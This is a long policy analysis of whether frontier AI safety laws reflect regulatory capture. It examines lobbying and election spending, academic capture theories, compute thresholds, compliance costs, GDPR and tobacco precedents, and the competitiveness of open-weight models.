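OpenAI spent $1.2 million on lobbying in the second quarter. Its total and Anthropic's together set a record, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026). Both companies had already broken their own records in the first quarter, when Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million (Axios, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*, 2026). The pair spent about $5.8 million over the half-year, against roughly $13 million for Meta. Meta again led the large technology companies in the third quarter, with $5.9 million (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* describes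 a jump in AI companies' spending that quarter, as both parties criticised the industry and regulation looked more likely.

These figures don't show whether a company supports or opposes safety rules, because American companies must disclose the subjects they lobby on but not which side they took. Meta's spending also covers privacy, content moderation, trade and digital taxes. Anthropic's second-quarter subjects included export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), and its lobbyists met Commerce Department officials. The department cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's best models in June, so Anthropic may have spent some of its lobbying money trying to restore that access.

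Judging by the spending totals, the companies that want regulation do not dominate in Washington. Meta, the large developer that has most consistently resisted safety rules, outspends Anthropic about three to one.

*Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, published by Ng's own DeepLearning.AI, reports that Amazon spent $17.89 million on lobbying in 2025, more than Alphabet ($13.10 million) or Microsoft ($9.36 million). It also discloses that Ng sits on Amazon's board. He joined in 2024, after the interview that made his accusation famous. The best-known scientist in the dispute therefore has ties to an incumbent as well as to start-ups. Amazon is also one of Anthropic's main investors, so it is hard to say in which direction his board seat might influence him.

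### Campaign money and the Bores race

Election spending is much larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million in donations to industry super PACs, and to groups that don't disclose their donors, ahead of the 2026 midterms. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The donors the report names are OpenAI, Anthropic, Altman, Greg Brockman, Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz. The Center, which campaigns for tighter limits on political money, compares the effort to the cryptocurrency industry's heavy election spending to fend off strict oversight.

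The Center's total combines money from donors on opposing sides. Leading the Future, a super PAC linked to Brockman and to Andreessen Horowitz, opposes candidates who want strict AI rules, while Public First Action supports them. Earle (2026) reported in the New York Post article *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* that Anthropic had given Public First Action $40 million in two donations, the second in late July. Citing disclosure reports, Earle adds that the group had kept most of its money in reserve and had spent only about $100,000 on an advertisement for Representative Nikki Budzinski of Illinois. If the Center's total includes the whole $40 million, the other named donors gave about $140 million.

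The two sides opposed each other in a Democratic primary in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, was running for Congress. Earle reports that groups affiliated with Anthropic spent about $10 million to help him, including $3 million from Public First Action. Despite this support, Bores lost to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher. Leading the Future had attacked Bores, but one primary can't show that the advertisements decided the race.

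The race is hard to reconcile with the broad form of the capture argument. Money tied to one leading AI company supported a candidate who had written a frontier safety law, while money tied to another opposed him. If incumbents as a class wanted such laws, OpenAI's allies would have had no reason to oppose him.

This evidence fits the narrower accusation against Anthropic better. The company's affiliates spent almost three times as much on one seat as the company had spent on federal lobbying in six months, and the money supported Bores, a legislator who would regulate its industry. Earle quotes James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat now at a think tank, as saying, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors". Under the law that Bores wrote, those competitors would have to be OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, because the final text exempts nearly everybody else from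 its main duties. OpenAI's allies acted as if they agreed that the law would hinder competitors, although they may simply dislike regulation. Sincere concern would also explain Anthropic's spending, and the donations alone are not enough to tell whether the motive was concern or competitive advantage.

Opponents of regulation have had even wealthier allies. Birhane and colleagues put Musk's spending on groups that supported Trump before the 2024 election at $250 million, more than the Center's total for all six AI donors. Musk was among those who spoke to Trump in the day before the White House called off the first testing order. His spending doesn't prove that the conversation led to the cancellation, but critics infer motive from money in Anthropic's case, and the same inference would apply here.

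Money does not explain every outcome either. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* traces how the Commerce Department went from mocking safety concerns to reviewing models. In June 2025 Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the government's AI Safety Institute and complained of regulation imposed "under the guise of national security". Less than a year later, the renamed institute was preparing to carry out the reviews. The shift came after the National Security Agency tried a model that could find security holes in widely used software.

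### Two opposite theories of capture

Academics who write about AI and capture disagree about what companies want from the state. Some share Ng's worry. *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025), an article by Thomas Metcalf whose abstract the Longterm Wiki reproduces, calls AI safety "a field with enormous potential for such regulatory capture". Metcalf describes the harms that captured safety rules could do and criticises several proposed remedies. He argues from the conditions that favour capture and does not measure anything. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article, adopts his three conditions: the technology changes fast, companies know more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Under these conditions, lawmakers who know they lack expertise ask for it from companies that have a stake in the answer.

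All three conditions hold in AI. They predict that companies will have influence, but not how companies will use it. A firm that knows more than its regulator can persuade officials to require expensive tests of everyone or to require nothing.

Ball, who opposes a central AI regulator, concedes that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades, and says they have more often exploited existing rules. Ball worries more that other lobbies, such as lawyers, doctors and universities, could use an AI regulator to protect their professions from competition by machines. This would also be capture in Stigler's sense, but it has played almost no part in the political argument.

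Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies use safety work to get weak rules for themselves, the reverse of Ng's mechanism. They start from law professor Tim Wu's 2003 study of file-sharing services, whose designers built their software to get around copyright law, and ask whether AI companies' safety methods can do something similar.

Their clearest example concerns evaluations, the tests companies run to see whether a model has dangerous abilities. It works in three steps:

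1. A company publishes a voluntary policy, promising extra safeguards if tests show that a model has crossed a danger line. It presents the tests as rigorous enough to rely on.
2. When legislators propose to make such duties compulsory, the company says that the science of testing is too young for detailed law.
3. Governments and companies then pay for research to mature the science, which makes the voluntary system look more respectable and postpones the law.

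Yew and Judge quote Amodei's 2024 letter on SB 1047, which called the immaturity of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had made a similar point to the US government in 2023. Yew and Judge find that companies also invoke "open source" to seek lighter rules. Google asked the EU to exempt open-source software from the AI Act, and an alliance that included Meta and IBM asked California for exceptions throughout SB 1047. If Yew and Judge are right, companies can use openness as a lobbying tool as much as they can use safety.

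They rely on close reading of public documents and say that the safety methods may work as promised, so their evidence can't distinguish a tactic from an honest opinion. Testing for dangerous abilities was immature in 2024, and Ng, who had no safety policy to protect, also thought detailed rules were premature.

Later events partly test whether Amodei's point about young science was only a way to stall. If it was, we would expect Anthropic to have kept making it, but in June 2026 he dropped it and asked for compulsory tests. However, the draft bill Anthropic was showing to Congress that autumn let evaluators certify themselves, which is much closer to the arrangement Yew and Judge describe. OpenAI fits their account better, because its March 2025 proposals offered the government voluntary cooperation on safety in return for protection from state laws.

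### What the experts and the records add

The interviews by Wei and colleagues suggest the same conclusion as Yew and Judge's work. Wei's team talked to experts for 40 to 60 minutes each, gave them a list of ways industry can influence policy, and asked which mattered for AI.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Direct advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
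| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Control of information | 9 |
| Status of technology executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Only three interviewees brought up the use of AI policy to hurt competitors, which is the central claim of the capture argument. One doubted that this was yet a goal for AI companies, which had barely begun to make money. Another thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. Most interviewees did not believe that American AI policy was already captured. Wei and colleagues cite reporting that firms which support regulation in public are often much less supportive in private. The Brussels documents and Anthropic's draft bill both support this.

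The researchers interviewed only a small sample, picked partly through referrals, in January and February 2024, before SB 1047 and the later fights. A company that barely made money then may have more to protect now. Still, if incumbents had been pushing in 2023 for strict rules to shut out rivals, congressional staff and policy researchers should have been among the first to notice.

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, coded about 15 hours of testimony from all six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, beginning with the one at which Altman asked for licences. Leach found three recurring beliefs: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies building it serve the national interest. Industry witnesses voiced these beliefs and senators repeated them, often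 without the witnesses' qualifications. For example, Altman had said that current systems could not yet cure cancer, but Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's productive uses. Blumenthal also said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen".

Leach argues that industry won by making slowdowns look unrealistic long before anybody drafted a bill. This is agenda-setting, the channel that Wei's interviewees named most often. But Leach cannot know what senators believed before the hearings, and politicians would probably believe that technology creates wealth without hearing it from a chip company. The industry's share of the witnesses is also unclear, since the paper counts 21 people who testified but gives the industry's representatives as ten of 16.

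Leach's interpretation of Altman's remarks to senators shows how hard this kind of evidence is to use. Altman said a new law should not stop small companies, open-source models or independent researchers, and Leach treats this as a familiar tactic in which large firms hide behind small ones. But if Altman had not asked for that protection, Ng and Andreessen would have accused him of pulling up the ladder. If asking and not asking both count as proof of self-interest, then neither is evidence of it, and the rule has to be judged by its text.

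*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for a different kind of influence, through the public comments that federal agencies usually invite before they act. Scholars have worried that well-funded companies could swamp officials with technical material. The researchers collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals or requests for information related to AI, and used a language model to extract every source cited in them.

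In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses. Businesses were no more likely than others to cite their own work, but 64 percent of their self-citations were to papers without peer review, compared with 38.5 percent for universities. Trade associations cited laws and government documents far more than individual companies did, which may mean that companies leave legal arguments to the associations.

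Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that comments *alone* (their emphasis) let industry capture regulators through information. This doesn't rule out capture by other means, since a company with a hundred lobbyists can influence policy without citing research. The study also counts citations without tracing whether any agency changed a rule, and legislatures, not agencies, decided most of the seven cases. The study does undercut the companies' frequent demand for "evidence-based" policy, since they supply less of the evidence than the people who ask for more regulation.

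News coverage shows a similar pattern. Birhane and colleagues found their 249 instances of capture mechanisms in articles published around four events: the final negotiations on the EU AI Act and the summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Their coding scheme has 27 mechanisms, and the two most common groups were framing public debate and evading existing laws or straining their interpretation, neither of which involves asking for a new law. The scheme covers only capture, so it can't be used to record cases where a company supports a rule for good reasons, and articles about summits are likely to feature many executives talking about innovation.

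### Is there direct evidence of intent?

Critics in the seven cases produced no internal document in which an AI company plans to use a safety rule against small or open developers. The 2026 trial in Musk v. OpenAI made some of OpenAI's internal papers public, but it concerned whether the company had betrayed its charitable founding purpose. The critics did not base their accusations of regulatory capture on anything from the trial.

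The closest things to direct evidence are Sutskever's admission that OpenAI kept its models closed more because of competition than safety, Anthropic's hidden limit on Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's 2022 white paper for European officials, and the draft bill that Anthropic showed to Congress. The first two concern the companies' own products, not legislation.

In both documents that companies wrote privately for officials, they asked for weaker rules than critics of capture would predict. Two documents are a small sample, and they may not be typical, since journalists and campaigners who want stricter rules have more reason to look for evidence of companies resisting them. Someone may still find a memo about crushing open models. But Sacks, Andreessen and LeCun made a confident claim about the companies' intent, and the documentary evidence so far is mostly against it.

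### Does philanthropy count?

A different version of the accusation concerns the safety movement's donors. R Street casts safety advocates as the "Baptists" whose sincere worries serve the incumbents. The AI Now Institute, a group on the left that wants much tougher regulation of technology companies, has argued that philanthropic interest in extinction risk helped strengthen the government's ties with industry.

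The regulatory-capture argument has some merit. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for a large share of AI safety work, invested in the same round. Both investors also funded groups that lobby on AI law, which is relevant when those groups give evidence.

Whether to call this capture depends on the definition. For Wei and colleagues, capture requires both *industry* influence and a result that harms the public, so a charity's grant doesn't qualify unless the donor is acting for a company. *Law Proofing the Future* quotes a broader definition from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, under which capture is any process by which "special interests affect state intervention in any of its forms". That definition covers philanthropists, but it also covers trade unions,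 churches, Andreessen Horowitz and R Street, so calling something capture in this sense doesn't imply that anything is wrong with it.

A more useful test is whether the groups supported the positions of Anthropic, the company their donors own shares in, and several did not. The sponsors of SB 1047 kept pushing the bill while Anthropic asked for weaker enforcement. When Anthropic's draft bill leaked, Nathan Calvin of Encode was among its angriest critics. Tallinn's institute organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause in training that would have stopped Anthropic's work too. Donors' shares may have influenced these groups in less visible ways, but on the bills they often wanted stricter rules than Anthropic did.

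The stronger complaint is that a few donors who share one worry can distort what legislators hear, even if everybody involved is honest. Their worry gets fellowships, think tanks and draft bills, while concerns without rich patrons, such as discrimination or the treatment of data workers, get fewer. Industry does the same thing on a larger scale. One of Wei's interviewees pointed to a trade association that spent $25 million on advertisements about the benefits of AI, and others described companies paying for technical staff in government. Disclosing who funds which adviser would help with both donor and industry influence, but legislators would still need evidence about the models to judge whether a warning is true.

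## Whether safety rules have hurt small and open-weight developers

A safety rule can ruin a small firm even if nobody intends it to, and legislators should care about that harm regardless of who asked for the rule. The direct record is short because the EU's duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force. Anyone judging now whether safety rules have hurt small and open-weight developers has to rely mostly on the laws' thresholds, cost estimates, the experience of other industries and the state of the open-weight market.

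### How many developers the rules cover

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, identified 33 models from twelve developers that were trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, the newest from mid-2025. Most of the developers were rich companies such as Google, Meta and Nvidia, but Inflection, Mistral and Z.ai were much smaller. Only two of Epoch's estimates, for xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, though it gave no figure for several OpenAI and Google models.

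The number has grown since. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high one. The earlier 33 models came from 12 developers, or 2.75 per developer. At that ratio, 30 models would come from about 11 developers, with roughly 4 developers in the low scenario and 29 in the high one. Nine of the original 12 developers probably had more than $500 million in revenue. If the same share holds, perhaps 8 of the 11 would face the main duties under the state laws.

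| Rule | Compute (FLOP) | Money test | Developers covered worldwide, rough estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10²⁶ | Training run above $100 million | Fewer than 11 |
| California, New York and Illinois laws, light duties | 10²⁶ | None | 11 |
| The same laws, main duties | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million | 8 |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | 10²⁵ | None | At least 12 |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced in July 2026, first tier | 10²⁶ | None | 11 |
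| FRONTIER Act, "large" tier | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $50 million and $1 billion of AI spending | 5 to 11 |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" tier | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $5 billion and $10 billion of AI spending | 5 |

These numbers are probably low, because Epoch counts only notable, publicly known models. WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025) explains that the state laws also count the computation used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But an official estimate is in the same range. In a proposed reporting rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), the US Commerce Department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and computing clusters, all of them "well-resourced technology companies".

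Unlike the other thresholds, the European one probably already covers a challenger: Epoch estimates that Mistral, Europe's best-known, trained two models above 10²⁵ FLOP, which would put it in the Act's strictest tier. The main duties in California's SB 53 would not have applied to either model. For critics, the European threshold is therefore a better example of a frontier rule that treats a challenger like an incumbent than anything in SB 53.

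New York's law, as first signed, had an unusual clause aimed at cheap models. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, it counted a model as a frontier model if its developer had trained it by distillation from another frontier model and had spent more than $5 million on computation. Many challengers use distillation to catch up, but the clause would have missed most of them because a developer also had to have spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. The final version of the law dropped the clause.

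Federal drafts have differed on whether to exempt firms with little revenue. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a draft bill from June 2026 covered only frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* calls this the "Ilya loophole", presumably after Ilya Sutskever, whose start-up has raised billions of dollars without selling a product. The FRONTIER Act closed the loophole by setting no revenue minimum for its first tier. A start-up with no revenue could therefore be fined up to $1 million per violation per day for missing a transparency report, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The state laws fine only large developers, so the federal bill is harsher on small ones on this point.

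### How a fixed compute threshold ages

A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP was meant to single out the most powerful models, but computation gets cheaper every year. Epoch estimates that training GPT-4 in 2022 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) uses Epoch's figure of $41 million for that run, or roughly $20 million per 10²⁵ FLOP. Amodei said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, cost "a few $10M's". If that means $30 million, and Epoch's estimate of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP is right, 10²⁵ FLOP cost roughly $8 million.

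That is a fall of about 35 percent a year, but from only two points. Epoch inferred the second compute figure from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A more cautious projection starts from $10 million in 2024 and assumes that the price falls by 30 percent a year:

cost in year *t* = cost in 2024 × 0.7^(*t* − 2024)

| Year | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $10 million | $100 million |
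| 2026 | $4.9 million | $49 million |
| 2028 | $2.4 million | $24 million |
| 2030 | $1.2 million | $12 million |

If the price falls by only 20 percent a year, 10²⁶ FLOP will still cost $26 million in 2030. A long chip shortage could slow the fall further. The table also leaves out the cost of researchers and failed experiments. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that staff cost tens of millions of dollars for models like GPT-4, about as much as the chips. So a firm that can afford $5 million of computation can't necessarily build a good model.

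Even so, Sacks's warning about 10²⁵ FLOP is right about the direction. By 2030 a seed-stage start-up or a well-funded university could afford such a training run. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch's median projection for 10²⁶ FLOP is 235 models by 2030. In California, a newcomer above the threshold would have only the light duties. In Europe, it would have all the systemic-risk duties unless it persuaded the Commission that its model posed no such risk. An ageing threshold is therefore a much bigger problem for the EU's law than for the American ones.

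Keeping a compute threshold fixed as training gets cheaper isn't obviously a flaw. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP can help someone build a weapon. If the training run gets cheaper, the model is no less dangerous, and more people can make one. Better algorithms also mean that 10²⁶ FLOP will produce a more capable model in 2030 than it did in 2024. Legislators who worry about what a model can do therefore have a reason to leave the threshold alone, though those who worry about the newest and least understood models have a reason to raise it.

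### Ways to update a threshold

Legislators have several remedies for the ageing of compute thresholds. The first is a money test, as in SB 1047 and SB 53. As the price of compute falls, a fixed dollar threshold for training cost allows more compute before the rules apply. If $100 million bought 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024, it buys about 2 × 10²⁶ now. Revenue tests protect start-ups more directly, but the obligations begin abruptly at the threshold. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports a worry that companies will stay just below 10²⁶ FLOP or arrange their business to avoid the $500 million line. A company could avoid the rules by stopping a training run early, but not by splitting in two, because the law counts the revenue of affiliates.

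The second remedy is a process for revising the thresholds. California's technology department must send the legislature its first recommendations by 1 January 2027. The European Commission can amend its threshold itself. The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, and the summary mentions no power to lower them. This would protect small developers from outdated thresholds, but it would also give large ones something to lobby for, because one official could exempt them from the law without a vote in Congress.

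The third is to cover only models near the frontier, for example those trained with more than a tenth of the computation of the largest run. Epoch expects about 11 such models to appear in 2030, compared with 235 above 10²⁶ FLOP. Start-ups would know they were exempt without asking a lawyer, unless they were trying to match Google. But companies keep the size of their training runs secret, so an agency would have to collect the figures and publish a threshold every year. A model could also become exempt because a rival had built a bigger one, even though the exempted model was no safer than before.

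Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, objected that the Commerce Department's proposed compute thresholds might miss high-performing models while burdening open-source projects (Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*). The first concern has grown stronger, because distillation and better algorithms let developers get strong models from less computation. The second was hard to support in 2024, when the department believed that all or virtually all models in use fell below its threshold.

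### What compliance costs

There are few estimates of the cost, and the people who made them had a stake in the answer. The only official American figure comes from that same Commerce proposal, which would have required companies training models above 10²⁶ FLOP to report every quarter on their plans, security and safety tests, and to answer the department's follow-up questions within 30 days. The department estimated a total burden of 5,000 hours a year across all companies. At $200 an hour that is $1 million, or about $67,000 each for 15 companies and $200,000 each for five.

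An agency that wants a rule has a reason to underestimate its cost, and the estimate covers paperwork, not the safety tests themselves. The department never put the rule into effect because Trump rescinded the executive order behind it, so nobody could compare the estimate with actual costs.

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of a heavier set of duties, the strictest version that the European Parliament had proposed for general-purpose models. For models between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP, the estimate was 0.07 to 1.34 percent of total investment, or at most $134,000 for a $10 million project. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, wrote the memo to argue for stricter rules and called the costs "negligible" despite what it considered conservative assumptions. Start-ups would want to check those assumptions, but the upper estimate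 would have to be too low by a factor of about 15 for compliance to take a fifth of the project's budget.

Outside audits may be the largest expense, but nobody has estimated their price. Illinois will require them from 2028, and the FRONTIER Act would make the biggest developers keep a licensed evaluator on permanent retainer. The price will depend on how many qualified evaluators exist. The bill's drafters seem to have worried about this, since the bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the market for evaluators and their independence from the AI industry. Nobody has estimated the cost of delay either, though neither California nor New York makes a developer wait for approval.

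### Lessons from data protection law

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is the best-studied case of a technology law that hurt small firms. It took effect on 25 May 2018. Vance used it as his example in Paris. Economists have measured its effects in three markets.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg's *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) tracked the outside suppliers of advertising, analytics and similar tools that more than 27,000 leading websites used before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect. Within a week, the websites had cut their use of such suppliers by 15 percent. They were more likely to keep the biggest ones, and market concentration rose by 17 percent, mostly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely.

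Jia, Jin and Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU with deals in the United States after the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect. In an early version of their study, from 2018, they found that the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6 percent relative to American ones, and that the average deal shrank by 39.6 percent. The study covers only the first months under the law, when investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would behave. If some of them moved their money to American firms, the comparison also overstates the total loss.

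The third study, *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022) by Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. After GDPR took effect, about a third of the available apps disappeared and new apps arrived at half the previous rate. Many of the apps that disappeared had few users, but the fall in new apps matters more, because nobody can tell in advance which ones would have succeeded. Since most developers in the store could have European users, the study has no obvious unaffected group for comparison.

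These studies support the view that technology rules can favour incumbents, including incumbents who never wanted them. The GDPR applies to companies of almost any size that handle Europeans' personal data, with a few small concessions, so a two-person app developer had to comply. The frontier laws exempt that developer completely. The investment and app results are therefore weak evidence about the effects of SB 53, but they give reason for concern about laws on uses of AI, such as Colorado's, and about any frontier law that has no revenue test and whose threshold smaller developers come to meet over time.

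The study of websites applies better to AI safety rules. Websites dropped small suppliers partly because they thought large ones were safer, and exempting small firms doesn't remove that motive. An exemption could even strengthen it, as France, Germany and Italy feared in 2023 when they rejected one for their own start-ups. The rebound by the end of 2018 suggests such effects can be temporary, but the advertising market shows they can persist where enforcement is strict.

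*Law Proofing the Future*, by the law professor Gregory Dickinson, makes the broader argument that new technologies repeatedly provoke wonder, fear and then laws that entrench incumbents. It draws on the history of printing, comic books and elevators. The argument is a reason for caution about technology laws in general, but it depends on what a law requires and of whom. Dickinson would rather rely on ordinary liability, which usually has no exemption for small firms.

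### The tobacco comparison

The 2009 Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act is the nearest precedent for a market leader openly supporting regulation of its own product. Philip Morris, which sold about half of all cigarettes in the United States, backed the law. Its rivals Reynolds and Lorillard opposed it, and critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". The law gave the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco and restricted advertising, which does little harm to a company with the best-known brand. It also required approval for new products but let those already on sale in February 2007 stay on the market.

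The tobacco comparison partly supports the capture argument because it shows that a market leader can want strict rules for commercial reasons. *Understanding Philip Morris's Pursuit of US Government Regulation of Tobacco* (McDaniel and Malone, 2005) draws on the company's internal documents and concludes that it wanted to repair its public image, look responsible and improve its position in lawsuits. Nobody has obtained documents like that from an AI company about safety law.

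The market effects are less clear. Philip Morris held about half the market a decade later, but a large, stable share is also to be expected in a declining industry with strong brands. The first new cigarettes the agency cleared belonged to Lorillard, which had opposed the law. Approval was slow, though, coming in 2013, four years after the law passed.

The tobacco law sheltered existing companies' products and put the burden of approval on new ones. The frontier laws instead put the burden on the largest developers and leave most newcomers alone, so the tobacco example has little bearing on transparency laws. It is far more relevant to a licensing system that would let models already on sale stay there while every new one waited for approval. Legislators drafting a licensing system should check for such a provision.

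### The open-weight market in late 2026

If regulation were badly hurting open-weight developers, their models should be falling behind closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tracks the gap between the best of each.

| Measure | Date | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch, general ability | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch, general ability | May 2026 | 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, cybersecurity | August 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
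| Epoch, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The four-month gap between open models and the frontier since January 2026 is about as large as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, according to Epoch AI. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported the British estimate. The true gap may be wider than public tests suggest, since developers can train for questions they already know. A LessWrong analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, estimates the gap at 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 on public ones. None of these figures shows that open models have stopped competing.

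Chinese companies lead the open market. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open model on Epoch's cybersecurity measure, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was its main rival. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that earlier open models had won attention but little paid work, while these two could do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz counted several large releases in mid-July alone, including Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model from the American start-up Thinking Machines. He found that the typical leading open model cost about 15 percent less to use than GPT-5.2, and the cheapest about 90 percent less.

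An American start-up released Inkling, a very large model, under a permissive licence six months after SB 53 took effect. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the law makes open release impossible, though one release can't show that nobody else was deterred.

Several companies moved away from open release, mostly for reasons unrelated to safety law. OpenAI stopped publishing its models, mainly for competitive reasons, years before any frontier law existed. Mistral kept its strongest model closed in February 2024, after the EU had agreed on its AI Act but before any of its obligations applied. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", citing safety concerns about superintelligence. He may also have wanted a return on Meta's spending.

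Cost is the simplest explanation for why small and open-weight developers struggle to stay at the frontier. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, and projected runs of more than $1 billion by 2027. That growth adds 140 percent to the cost each year, while the Future Society's highest estimate of compliance costs would add 1.34 percent. A company that gives away a billion-dollar model also needs another way to earn the money back, such as Meta's advertising or Alibaba's cloud business. Cottier and colleagues expect that only the best-funded organisations will be able to pay for frontier models, which would be true even without safety laws.

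American export controls limit the advanced chips that Chinese developers can buy. These national security controls are the government rule most likely to be slowing the leading open developers. Companies lobby on them, and Anthropic wants them tighter. Critics could make a stronger case that export controls help closed American companies against open rivals than that SB 53 does, though the controls began in 2022 and their stated purpose is to limit China's military use of AI.

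There is one good example of regulation taking open models away from small firms. In July 2024 Meta told Axios that it would withhold its next multimodal models, which process images as well as text, from the EU because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. When it released Llama 4 in April 2025, the licence gave companies based in the EU no rights in the multimodal models, so European start-ups lost a free model that American ones could use. However, Axios reported that the 2024 dispute was about data protection law and the use of Europeans' posts as training data, not the AI Act. Meta was also campaigning against European regulation at the time, so withholding the models had some political value to it.

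### Rules that would bind open weights specifically

Some proposals would burden open developers of any size in ways that closed developers could avoid. The clearest example is a ban on release without permission. A 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal would have set up a federal testing programme for the most advanced models. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that the bill prohibited deployment, expressly including open-source release, unless the developer took part. Developers also had to hand over their code, training data and weights on request. Handing over weights would not burden an open developer, which plans to publish them anyway, but handing over training data would be harder, because even most open-weight developers keep it private. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would work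 in a similar way.

Liability for later modifications is the next most burdensome rule, because the developer would be responsible for the actions of people it can't supervise. SB 1047 would have imposed this liability above its thresholds. The SAFE AI Act could impose it for an AI agent running on a stranger's computer. Legislators can limit this burden by holding the original developer responsible only for dangers it could have found by testing the model with its safeguards removed.

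The FRONTIER Act's emergency power is less of a threat to open developers than it looks. It would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days. A closed developer would have to switch off its product. Like the power in Anthropic's draft bill, this power would bind an open developer mainly before release, when officials know least about how people will use the model.

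The objection to all such rules has weakened in one respect, because the danger is easier to show than it was in 2024. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. But GLM-5.3 was made by Z.ai in Beijing, and an American licensing law would bind Thinking Machines in San Francisco far more reliably than it would bind Z.ai. Once Z.ai has published its weights, anyone can download them from a server outside the United States. An American rule on open release could therefore put American open developers out of business while leaving most of the danger in place, unless China adopted a similar rule.
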